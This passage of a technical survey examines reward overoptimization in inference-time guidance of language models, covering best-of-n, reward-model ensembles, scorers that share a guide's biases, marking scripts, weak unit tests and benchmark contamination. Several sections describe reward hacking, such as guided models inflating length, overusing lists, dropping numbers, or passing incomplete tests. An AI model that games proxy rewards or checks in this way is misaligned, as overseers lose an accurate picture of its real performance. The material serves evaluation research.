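The true reward peaks at a guidance strength of 2. The scorer with the length bonus moves the peak to 3, so a sweep that ended there would show no decline. At a strength of 4, guidance has lost its benefit, but this scorer still shows most of its maximum gain. The scorer with the length penalty underrates guidance. Its scores peak at 1, show no benefit at 2, and show a large loss at 4, where readers would find the answers no worse on average than unguided ones.

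Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that, because the covariance in their formula involves only unguided answers, a researcher can score one batch of them with both the guide and a gold signal and estimate the gain before running any guidance. When the same model guided and scored, fewer than a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough, though strong guidance required more. The same batch could also be used to compare several scorers.

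Their own experiments use one reward model per task for both selection and scoring. Best-of-n with up to 10,000 samples came close to the highest average reward possible at each divergence, while three training methods fell well short. These results show how efficiently each method raises a given reward. If that reward includes a length bonus, the most efficient method is also the most efficient at making responses longer.

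### Reward models that share a pretrained model

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this distortion with real reward models by controlling what the guide and the scorer had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which set their starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per size and task.

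On held-out human comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Best-of-n showed differences that this test had missed. The table gives the average reward of the selected summary for the 3-billion-parameter models, according to three kinds of scorer.

| Scorer | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=8$ | $n=64$ | Gain at $n=64$ |
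|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that made the selection | 0.67 | 1.31 | 2.16 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model | 0.67 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Others fine-tuned from different pretrained models | 0.67 | 1.16 | 1.81 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Compared with the gain in the last row, a reward model that scores its own selections overstates the gain by about a third, and a scorer with the same pretrained model overstates it by 17%. Even the gain in the last row is probably too high, because all 25 models learned from the same human labels and would repeat any systematic mistake in them. Larger models did not close the gap. When the scorer had a different pretrained model, the measured gain was 80% of the self-scored gain at the smallest size, 74% at the middle size and 76% at the largest.

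These curves are all still rising at $n = 64$, so they show no overoptimization. For the largest models, the confirmed share of the gain is the same at $n = 2$ as at $n = 64$, which resembles the effect of independent, normally distributed noise. The choice of scorer can therefore inflate a reported gain substantially even at strengths where guidance does no harm.

Shared pretraining weakens ensembles in the same way. At $n = 64$, a larger T5 reward model scored the answers chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model above unguided answers on 85.3% of prompts. Averaging five reward models built from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five built from different pretrained models raised it to 90.0%. The reward models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared a pretrained model and learned from a gold model's labels. Eisenstein and colleagues trained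 on human labels and reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles.

Some errors remained in both kinds of ensemble. The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, which moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-64 does. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them short and led the model to leave out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave these changes a higher reward. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ in useful ways on borderline cases but extrapolate in the same direction far from the training data.

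Theory agrees with this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, guidance by its mean reward approaches guidance by the average reward that the training process produces. Any mistake in that average remains. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, derive the cost for questions with two possible answers. They assume $m$ equally good models whose evidence for the right answer has a mean of 1, a variance of $\sigma_0^2$ and a correlation of $\eta$ between any two models. The accuracy of the combined verdict is

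$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma_0^2\,\big(1 + \eta(m-1)\big)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma_0 = 1$, one model is right 84% of the time and five independent models are right 99% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, five models reach only 90%, and no number of them can exceed 92%, which two independent models would achieve.

A researcher who knows the correlations can in principle correct for them by giving less weight to redundant models. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tried this on grade-school mathematics problems, using four language models' probabilities to choose among sampled answers. They estimated the correlations from 200 questions with known solutions. Compared with equal weights, the correction raised accuracy from 56.0% to 62.9% when Qwen2 wrote the answers, but lowered it from 55.5% to 43.4% when Gemma 3 wrote them. The drop probably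 occurred because the estimated correlations were too unstable to use.

### Scorers from outside the guide's family

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two scorers on their models tuned by reinforcement learning: the larger T5 reward model, trained on the same human comparisons as the guides, and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons. They prompted PaLM 2 to pick the better answer. Its judgments showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the divergence grew. The researchers conclude that a scorer trained on the guide's preference data can overestimate performance. The comparison does not isolate the data as the cause, because PaLM 2 also belongs to a different model family and judged pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately.

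For best-of-n, both scorers ranked ensembles above single reward models, so a scorer trained on some of the same data as the guide can still order methods correctly when the guidance is mild.

Wang and colleagues tested their method by steering with one reward model and scoring with another. The method reshapes the guide's reward into a bounded score that rises steeply around a threshold set for each prompt. In three such tests, answers guided by the reshaped reward scored 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06 points higher than answers guided by the original reward. The sizes of these gains mean little because the scorers use different scales. The tests also didn't score unguided answers, so they support the claim that reshaping improves guidance but not the claim that guidance improves the base model.

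The same researchers measured how far their reward models disagree. Qwen3-8B wrote ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. UltraRM and a Skywork model based on Qwen ordered 40.3% of the pairs of answers differently, compared with 50% for random rankings. They ranked the same answer first for 19.7% of prompts, compared with 10% by chance. UltraRM and a Skywork model based on Llama disagreed less, on 31.0% of pairs. All three are public reward models trained to reflect preferences, but switching from one to another would change much of what counts as a good answer. These figures don't show which model is closest to human opinion.

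In another test, they added random noise to the guide's reward and scored the answers with the original reward. With *ARGS*, the average reward fell from 3.23 to 3.14 on one dataset and rose from 3.26 to 3.31 on another. This shows that guidance tolerates independent noise. The test cannot reveal systematic errors in the original reward, because the guide and the scorer share them.

Judges and answer keys can be further removed from the guide. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, steer with a reward model but score helpfulness with Gemini 2.5 Pro and reasoning by correct answers. Their method inserts tokens suggested by the reward model's gradient wherever the base model is uncertain. As a baseline they ran *ARGS*, and its apparent value depended on the scorer:

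| Base model and method | Gemini's helpfulness score | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unguided | 8.03 | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with *ARGS* | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unguided | 7.66 | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B with *ARGS* | 8.09 | 37.3% |

On the larger model, guidance barely changed the helpfulness score but clearly improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. On the smaller model, which had a weaker guide, helpfulness improved and accuracy fell by about two points. The helpfulness and accuracy columns use different prompts, so part of the contrast may come from the tasks. Even so, either column alone would be misleading about how *ARGS* affects these models.

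### What guides and scorers share in ten papers

The table sets out the main arrangements in ten papers on guidance, seven of them from 2025 and 2026.

| Paper | What steers | What scores | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanov and colleagues (2024) | Reward model | The same reward model; GPT-4 | Everything in the reward test; GPT-4 is separate |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Public reward model | The same reward model; GPT-4; a second reward model in three tests | Everything in the main reward test |
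| Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) | Reward model for summaries or safety | The same reward model | Everything |
| Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) | T5 reward models, single or combined | A larger T5 reward model; PaLM 2 | Family and human labels with T5; neither with PaLM 2 |
| Berdoz and colleagues (2026) | A tuned model and its untuned version | An "oracle" reward model | On four of six datasets, the guide's data are part of the oracle's |
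| Zhou and colleagues (2024) | Small tuned GPT-2 and its untuned version | Gold reward model; GPT-4 Turbo in a separate test | The guide learned from the gold model's labels |
| Aouad and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3 reward models | Gold reward model with 70 billion parameters | The guides learned from the gold model's labels |
| Ding and colleagues (2025), general instructions | Small Llama or Qwen guide | Two public reward models | No model in common |
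| Lin and Zhang (2026) | Public reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro; correct answers | No model in common |
| Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), mathematics | Probabilities from four language models | Correct answers | 200 questions from the same benchmark set the weights |

In the first three rows, the average reward is mainly evidence that the search works. The scorers in the next four rows can reveal errors that the guide makes on its own, but they may repeat mistakes in the shared data or labels. Those in the last three rows have no obvious link to the guide. Separate models can still have similar biases, because developers often train on overlapping text and public preference data, and a judge may be related to the model that wrote the answers.

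### What the gold model's labels leave out

In the synthetic design, the guide's errors are its departures from the gold model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measured such errors in smaller proxies trained on 30,000 pairs that a gold model based on Llama 3 8B had relabelled. During reinforcement learning, the researchers paired each new answer with one from the initial model and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. They agreed 75.9% of the time when the new answer used only tokens that were plausible in context, judging by the proxy's training data, and 58.1% of the time when it contained other tokens, which is not far above chance.

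A gold model can thus reveal when a proxy extrapolates badly from its labels, but not when the labels themselves are wrong. A gold model that favours long answers passes this bias to the proxy through the labels, so it acts like the scorer with the length bonus. Choosing a proxy from a different model family does not prevent this.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* acknowledges that models judge more consistently than people and calls for tests in realistic settings. Coste and colleagues imitate part of people's inconsistency by reversing labels at random, but random reversals do not reproduce a preference that the gold model lacks, such as an expert reader's dislike of a subtle factual error.

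Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that training on comparisons teaches a reward model which answer is better but not by how much, so the gap between a learned reward and the true one can grow without increasing the training loss. Guidance strength multiplies these poorly determined differences. A gold model trained on comparisons has the same weakness, so a few answers with exaggerated scores can dominate its average.

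A gold signal can also differ from what the designers intend. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino use gold scores to set the weights of their combined models, and they warn that this can amplify undesirable behaviour when the calibration signal is misaligned. They recommend calibrating with gold or verifiable rewards, but a learned gold model can also be misaligned. In their mathematics experiment, the gold signal was whether the numerical answer was correct, which doesn't depend on any model's preferences.

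## Tasks with checkable answers

GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems used in the last of these experiments, includes the correct number for every question. Multiple-choice tests include the correct letter, and programming problems come with unit tests, which run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A short script can therefore mark thousands of answers without a language model.

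An answer key is appealing as a gold signal because nobody trains it, so it cannot pick up the guide's biases, such as a preference for long answers. Its errors come from misprints, ambiguous questions and the marking script, and have no obvious link to the guide's errors.

A marking script still makes mistakes, and their effect on a curve depends on whether guidance changes how often they happen. Suppose the script rejects a share $m$ of the right answers and accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy is $a$, the measured accuracy is

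$$A = a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

If $m$ and $f$ are the same at every guidance strength, the measured change in accuracy is the true change multiplied by $1-m-f$. Suppose a model guesses on a four-option test whenever it doesn't know the answer. A quarter of its guesses are right, so a ten-point loss of knowledge lowers its score by 7.5 points. The measured curve is flatter than the true one, but it peaks in the same place. The measurement becomes misleading when guidance changes $m$ or $f$, for example by favouring answers that the script can't parse.

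### Accuracy with up to 512 samples

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the steepest falls in accuracy on checkable tasks. Yu, Wu and Block used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST, a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, as the main proxy. They ran best-of-n with up to 512 samples on GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. Correct answers earned a true reward of 1, and incorrect answers earned 0.

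They also tested a remedy that penalises unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using up to 5,000 of the base model's answers to GSM8K training questions. The network's prediction error should be larger for unusual answers than for typical ones, so the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward before choosing the highest-scoring answer.

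| Benchmark | Reward model: peak | Reward model: $n=512$ | Reward and penalty: peak | Reward and penalty: $n=512$ | Penalty alone: peak | Penalty alone: $n=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, accuracy also rose and then fell with two newer Skywork reward models of similar size, and they did worse than OASST. The 95% intervals are mostly about one point or less, but they come from three resampled runs on the same questions, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

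### Wrong answers or unreadable ones

An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is suspiciously low. Most of the benchmark's tasks are yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would beat even the peak of 17.3%. The peak of 11.5% on MATH-500 is also low. Meta, which developed the base model, reports 48% on MATH, the larger benchmark that includes the 500 problems. Differences in prompts and sampling could explain part of that gap, but the script may also have marked many correct answers as wrong.

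Yu and colleagues give no rule for extracting answers from the generated text. In the prompt they print for GSM8K, they ask the model to write the final number after four hash signs (####). If they kept this wording for BigBench-Hard, where the right answer is often a letter or a word, a script that searches for a number would reject many correct answers.

The paper's explanation of its results also suggests that the script marked badly formatted answers as wrong. The researchers write that when the penalty acts alone on GSM8K, it at least filters out badly formatted answers, and that on easier problems most answers contain the correct result even though some ignore the format. This filtering could hardly raise accuracy if correct results counted regardless of format. The researchers also observe that many high-reward answers leave out the required format.

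Unreadable answers could produce the whole decline. If the script marks them all as wrong, measured accuracy is the share of readable answers times the accuracy among them. If 35% of the readable answers to BigBench-Hard were right at every $n$, a drop in the readable share from 49% to 5% would reproduce the reported fall from 17.3% to 1.7%. On GSM8K, the readable share would have to drop by only a tenth to reproduce the decline there.

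Truncation is another possible cause. The researchers capped answers at 500 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on the other two benchmarks, and found that the reward model favoured wordy answers. Longer answers are more likely to hit the cap before reaching a conclusion, so the reward model may have selected more unfinished answers as $n$ grew.

Some of the chosen answers were certainly wrong. One GSM8K problem asks for the difference in weight between two people's laundry, and the correct answer is 100 pounds. The reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 gives 50 after several lines of algebra. The two other high-reward answers that the paper prints are also wrong, and all three lack the hash signs. These examples show that the reward model can rank bad reasoning highly, but they don't show how much of the measured decline comes from this.

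Either cause would count as overoptimization by this gold signal. If the answers are only unreadable, a program can discard unreadable candidates before the reward model chooses, or a better script can recover the results afterwards. Neither step helps if the reasoning is wrong. Reporting the share of readable answers at each $n$ would distinguish the two causes.

Much of the penalty's benefit may come from choosing answers in the usual format. The paper's text gives the penalty's weight as 0.2, but a table of settings gives 0.8. The larger value fits the results, because in a separate test on GSM8K a weight of 0.2 left accuracy at 72.5% for $n=512$, while 0.8 gave 81.0%. At 0.8, the familiarity score counts for four times as much as the reward, and on the two harder benchmarks the penalty worked better without the reward. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is a relative figure that compares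 the new method's peak with the reward model's result at $n=512$. With both at $n=512$, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

Multiple-choice questions can avoid the extraction problem. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tested a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on ScienceQA, a science test. They restricted its output to a single token, one of the letters A to E, so every answer was readable. They then paired the model with an artificial proxy that endorsed wrong options at a chosen rate. The model was right 63.4% of the time without the proxy, and following the proxy alone gave exactly the proxy's accuracy. Following a proxy that was right 40% of the time therefore lowered accuracy to about the level of random guessing on this test, and formatting played no part in the loss.

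### Up to 8,192 samples with four reward models

A broader set of accuracy curves shows that the effect of best-of-$n$ depends heavily on the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) generated about 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly drew sets of $n$ answers from them, with $n$ up to 8,192. They used GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and the college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy from the unguided base model to best-of-8,192, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%.

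| Base model | OASST (1.4 billion) | Gemma-RM (2 billion) | Llama-RM (3 billion) | ArmoRM (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

With OASST as the reward model, accuracy rose at first but ended below the unguided baseline for all four base models. The other three reward models still improved every base model at 8,192 samples, and in some cases accuracy never fell as samples were added. Best-of-n therefore does not always produce a rise and fall on GSM8K, and results from OASST alone would make the method look much more fragile than it is with a better reward model.

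For one GSM8K question, Huang and colleagues plotted each reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers separately. With ArmoRM, the highest-scoring correct answer scored above the highest-scoring incorrect one, so picking the top-scoring answer from a large enough sample would always give a correct answer. Yano and colleagues compare the same two top scores.

MMLU was less informative than GSM8K. With Phi-3-Mini and OASST, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% on both, but the standard error was 5.5% on MMLU and 1.1% on GSM8K, because the two MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions each.

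### Whether best-of-n is suboptimal

Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-n is suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (2026) later proved, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Adam Block co-wrote both papers. The two proofs can both be right because they use different measures of performance and error.

The earlier proof measures the reward model's error by the average squared gap between its score $\hat{r}$ and the true reward $r^*$, over answers from the base model $p$:

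$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[(\hat{r}(y) - r^*(y))^2\big].$$

It compares each method with some better model $\pi^*$. How hard $\pi^*$ is to match depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)}\right],$$

which is large if the base model rarely writes the answers that $\pi^*$ would give. Performance is the expected true reward. In the worst case, every method that works from samples and proxy scores falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Best-of-n does worse, because even with the best choice of $n$ its worst-case shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, leaving aside constants and logarithms.

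Best-of-n loses because one number has to do two jobs. A large $n$ makes it more likely that the sample contains a good answer, but also that it contains a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues' alternative separates the two. It aims to sample each answer with probability

$$p(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat{r}(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Drawing more candidates then brings the program closer to this fixed distribution, and performance has a guaranteed floor that does not drop as $n$ grows.

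With OASST, this method avoided the losses on GSM8K and improved the four base models by 0.3% to 5.2%. But with ArmoRM, plain best-of-8,192 scored higher than this method for all four. The comparison favoured the new method because the researchers reported its results at the best value of $\beta$ but fixed $n$ at 8,192.

Huang and colleagues explain the small differences by the type of task. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly with probability $a$. The natural target is the base model restricted to its correct answers, which multiplies the probability of each one by $1/a$. No correct answer is therefore much harder to reach than the average one, so their theory predicts that a well-chosen $n$ is nearly optimal. About $\tfrac{1}{a}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}$ samples are enough, again ignoring constants, which gives 46 for $a = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

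Sriraman and Block replace the expected reward with the win rate against the base model, counting ties as half a win, and the squared error with a pairwise error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. The pairwise error is the probability that the proxy and the true reward order two random answers from the base model differently, with a smaller penalty when only one of the two rewards ties the answers. They argue that this suits reward models better because reward models are trained on comparisons. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer scores higher.

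Under these definitions, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}} + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)} - M\right)_{+}\right], \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})},$$

where the subscript $+$ turns negative values into zero. The first term is the cost of overoptimization. It grows with $n$ because best-of-n can make any answer up to $n$ times as likely as before, including the answers that the proxy misjudges. The second term measures how much of $\pi^*$ remains out of reach with so few samples, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The researchers then prove that no method using only samples and proxy scores can improve on this trade-off in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor.

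Two imaginary methods can rank differently depending on the performance measure. One always returns an answer with a true reward of 1, which beats 99% of the base model's answers. The other returns an answer with a reward of 100 one time in ten and a median answer otherwise. If rewards are never negative, the second method has an expected reward of at least 10, but its win rate is only about 55%. The earlier proof relies on rare answers with a large effect on the average reward. These answers barely affect a win rate, because a win counts the same whatever its margin.

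For questions with right and wrong answers, the disagreement disappears. If a method's accuracy is $b$ and the base model's is $a$, the win rate is

$$b(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(b-a).$$

Ranking methods by win rate then gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K cannot show which theory better describes open-ended writing, where the two measures can differ.

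The later guarantee is also weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. The proof bounds the loss from overoptimization by $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ and then adds other terms. If a reward model misorders a quarter of all pairs, this bound reaches 1 at $n = 4$. Two win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee is uninformative from there on. Best-of-n often works well with much larger samples, presumably because the errors of real reward models aren't concentrated where they would do the most harm.

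In both papers, too large an $n$ can do harm. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block draw $N$ answers and return one at random from the top $N/M$, where $M$ is now a fixed setting. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $M = 10$, the answer comes from the best 100. Drawing more answers makes the cut-off more precise without making the selection stricter, so the guarantee doesn't worsen with $N$. Someone still has to choose $M$, and the researchers expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice.

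### Knowledge, reasoning and code with small guides

Zhou and colleagues left open whether a small guide can improve a large model's answers to questions with known solutions, or only their style. Liu and colleagues had tested this for proxy-tuning in 2024. Across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, guides with 7 billion parameters closed 88% of the gap between the untuned Llama-2 70B and its chat version. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, guidance raised accuracy from about 10% to about 32%, while the chat version reached about 52%. Guidance closed only about half of the gap in mathematics, compared with 88% across all the tests.

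Formatting probably inflated even that gain, because guidance by a chat model makes answers easier for the script to parse. The resulting change in $m$ makes guidance look better here, whereas a change in $m$ probably made best-of-n look worse in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

The clearest warning came from code tasks, where the guided model scored below its own smaller guide. The byte-level version in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* beat both of the models it combined, which is better evidence that combining models can improve results.

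### Programs that pass weak tests

Unit tests check a program only on the inputs that the test writer thought of. A sorting program that fails on empty lists will pass if no test includes an empty list. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examine resampling, in which a model generates solutions until one passes such a check. They point out that the available checkers for coding and reasoning also accept some incorrect solutions.

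More attempts cannot remove this error. Suppose a share $a$ of a model's programs is right, and the tests pass every right program and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The first program to pass is right with probability

$$\frac{a}{a + f(1-a)}.$$

If the tests pass 5% of wrong programs, a strong model that is right 60% of the time reaches 97% by resampling until a program passes. A weak model that is right 5% of the time reaches only 51%, however many attempts it makes, which is below the strong model's 60% on a single attempt. Extra samples make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change the probability that a passing program is right.

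If the tests that steer decoding also grade the final program, the measured accuracy approaches 100% for both models. This is the same problem as using one reward model to both steer and score, even though the tests are not trained. Grading with a separate, more thorough set of tests would expose many of the false passes.

The danger is smaller when a reward model chooses the program and the tests only grade it, because the selection doesn't directly exploit gaps in the tests. The share of wrong programs that pass could still change with guidance strength. For example, a reward model that favours tidy code for ordinary inputs might select more programs that fail only on unusual inputs. Measured accuracy would then hold steady or rise while true accuracy fell.

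### What an answer key leaves out

In mathematics, the answer key usually covers only the final result, so a solution with two cancelling mistakes gets full marks and a careful argument with a slip in the last line gets none. Huang and colleagues expect that grading the proof as well as the answer could reveal a larger gap between best-of-n and their own method, since a correct proof is much harder to find by sampling than a correct number.

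Scoring by accuracy can also reward bluffing. On a four-option question, a blind guess scores 0.25 marks on average, while saying "I don't know" scores zero. A guide that made the base model bluff would therefore raise its accuracy, even though users might prefer to know when it is unsure. Deducting marks for wrong answers would reduce this incentive, but none of the experiments above did so.

These tests can miss changes in harmfulness and style. A guide might make the base model more willing to help with a dangerous request, or make its tone condescending, without changing its accuracy on GSM8K. The base model may also have memorised test questions and recall the answers instead of working them out.

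Many common requests, such as a condolence letter or advice about a job offer, have no correct answer to check against. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but all three of their benchmarks use questions with known answers. On open-ended requests, their penalty for unfamiliar answers might filter out original writing along with the reward model's mistakes.

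## Benchmark contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data. GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, and copies of their questions, often with solutions, have spread across the web and into tuning datasets. In a guidance study, the effect of contamination depends on which model was trained on the benchmark. A contaminated base model can hide a failure, a contaminated guide makes guidance look better than it is, and a contaminated reward model can delay the turning point.

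Most of the evidence comes from studies of base models and training. Its relevance to decoding-time guidance is inferred, although two experiments, one on best-of-n and one on token-level changes, come close to testing it.

### Base models that remember the answers

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the base model has memorised the answers to 40. Strong guidance lowers its accuracy on the other 60 from 50% to 40%.

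| | Memorised (40) | Other (60) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild guidance | 40 right | 30 right | 70% |
| Strong guidance, memorised answers survive | 40 right | 24 right | 64% |
| Strong guidance, a quarter of memorised answers lost | 30 right | 24 right | 54% |

If the memorised answers survive, the 10-point fall is measured as 6 points, because memorising a share $c$ of the questions multiplies the measured change by $1-c$. The turning point stays in the same place but is harder to detect. With 500 questions and independent answers at the two strengths, the clean fall from 50% to 40% is 3.2 times its standard error, while the contaminated fall from 70% to 64% is twice its standard error.

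Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested how common such memorisation is by giving models the first part of each question in several mathematics benchmarks and letting them continue. A model that reproduces the rest word for word has probably seen the question. The table shows how often models did this when given the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
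|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, the figures were 2% and 1%. Mathematical skill alone can't explain how a model correctly answers a question without being given its ending.

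Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, examined 20 benchmarks and found that some recent base models still reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Models with larger drops tended to assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests they had partly memorised it.

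Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly and 68% of old ones. Memorising a fifth of the old questions would explain the gap, because the model would otherwise have missed 40% of that fifth, or 8% of all the old questions. If guidance leaves the memorised answers intact, memorisation would make any measured fall in accuracy a fifth smaller. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap like this at almost every model size, and three of the four base models in the GSM8K experiments of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* came from those families. The losses in those experiments with the OASST reward model may therefore be somewhat larger on new questions.

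### When memorised answers survive guidance

Best-of-n can return only what the base model writes, so a reward model has little to choose between when all the candidates are nearly the same. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on 660 GSM8K test questions and held back the other 659. On the leaked questions, the sampled answers were close copies of the model's greedy-decoding answer, while on the held-back questions they varied widely.

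This protection weakens as $n$ grows. If a model answers a memorised question correctly 99% of the time, a set of 512 samples contains at least one wrong answer with probability $1 - 0.99^{512}$, or 99.4%. A reward model that scores a wrong answer well above the correct ones will select it. Memorisation therefore hides failures best when $n$ is small or the reward model's mistakes are mild.

Token-level guidance can instead break a memorised answer partway through, and then contamination exaggerates the failure. A small intervention is enough to do this. Whenever the last four tokens match part of the greedy answer, Hou and colleagues' method lowers the logit of that answer's next token to the second-highest logit. A clean Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters solved 21.9% of GSM8K questions on average, and the contaminated version solved 54.3%. The intervention reduced the contaminated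 model's accuracy to 29.8%. Someone who didn't know about the leak would see a loss of more than 24 points and might conclude that the intervention had damaged the model's reasoning, although the contaminated model still scored above the clean one.

Random sampling can have the same effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in their data. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes unlikely tokens more common, roughly halved accuracy at low contamination but cut it by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination. Accuracy fell most on long solutions, since a single wrong token can make the model depart from the memorised text. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and larger models may reproduce memorised solutions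 more reliably. Still, researchers who compare guided sampling with an unguided greedy baseline could mistake the effect of temperature for an effect of guidance.

### Gains from random rewards

Contamination can also make a useless training signal look effective. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with less informative ones. One of these was a coin flip. After 300 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 49.4% by the following amounts:

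| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with the random and wrong-label rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the rewards other than correctness changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

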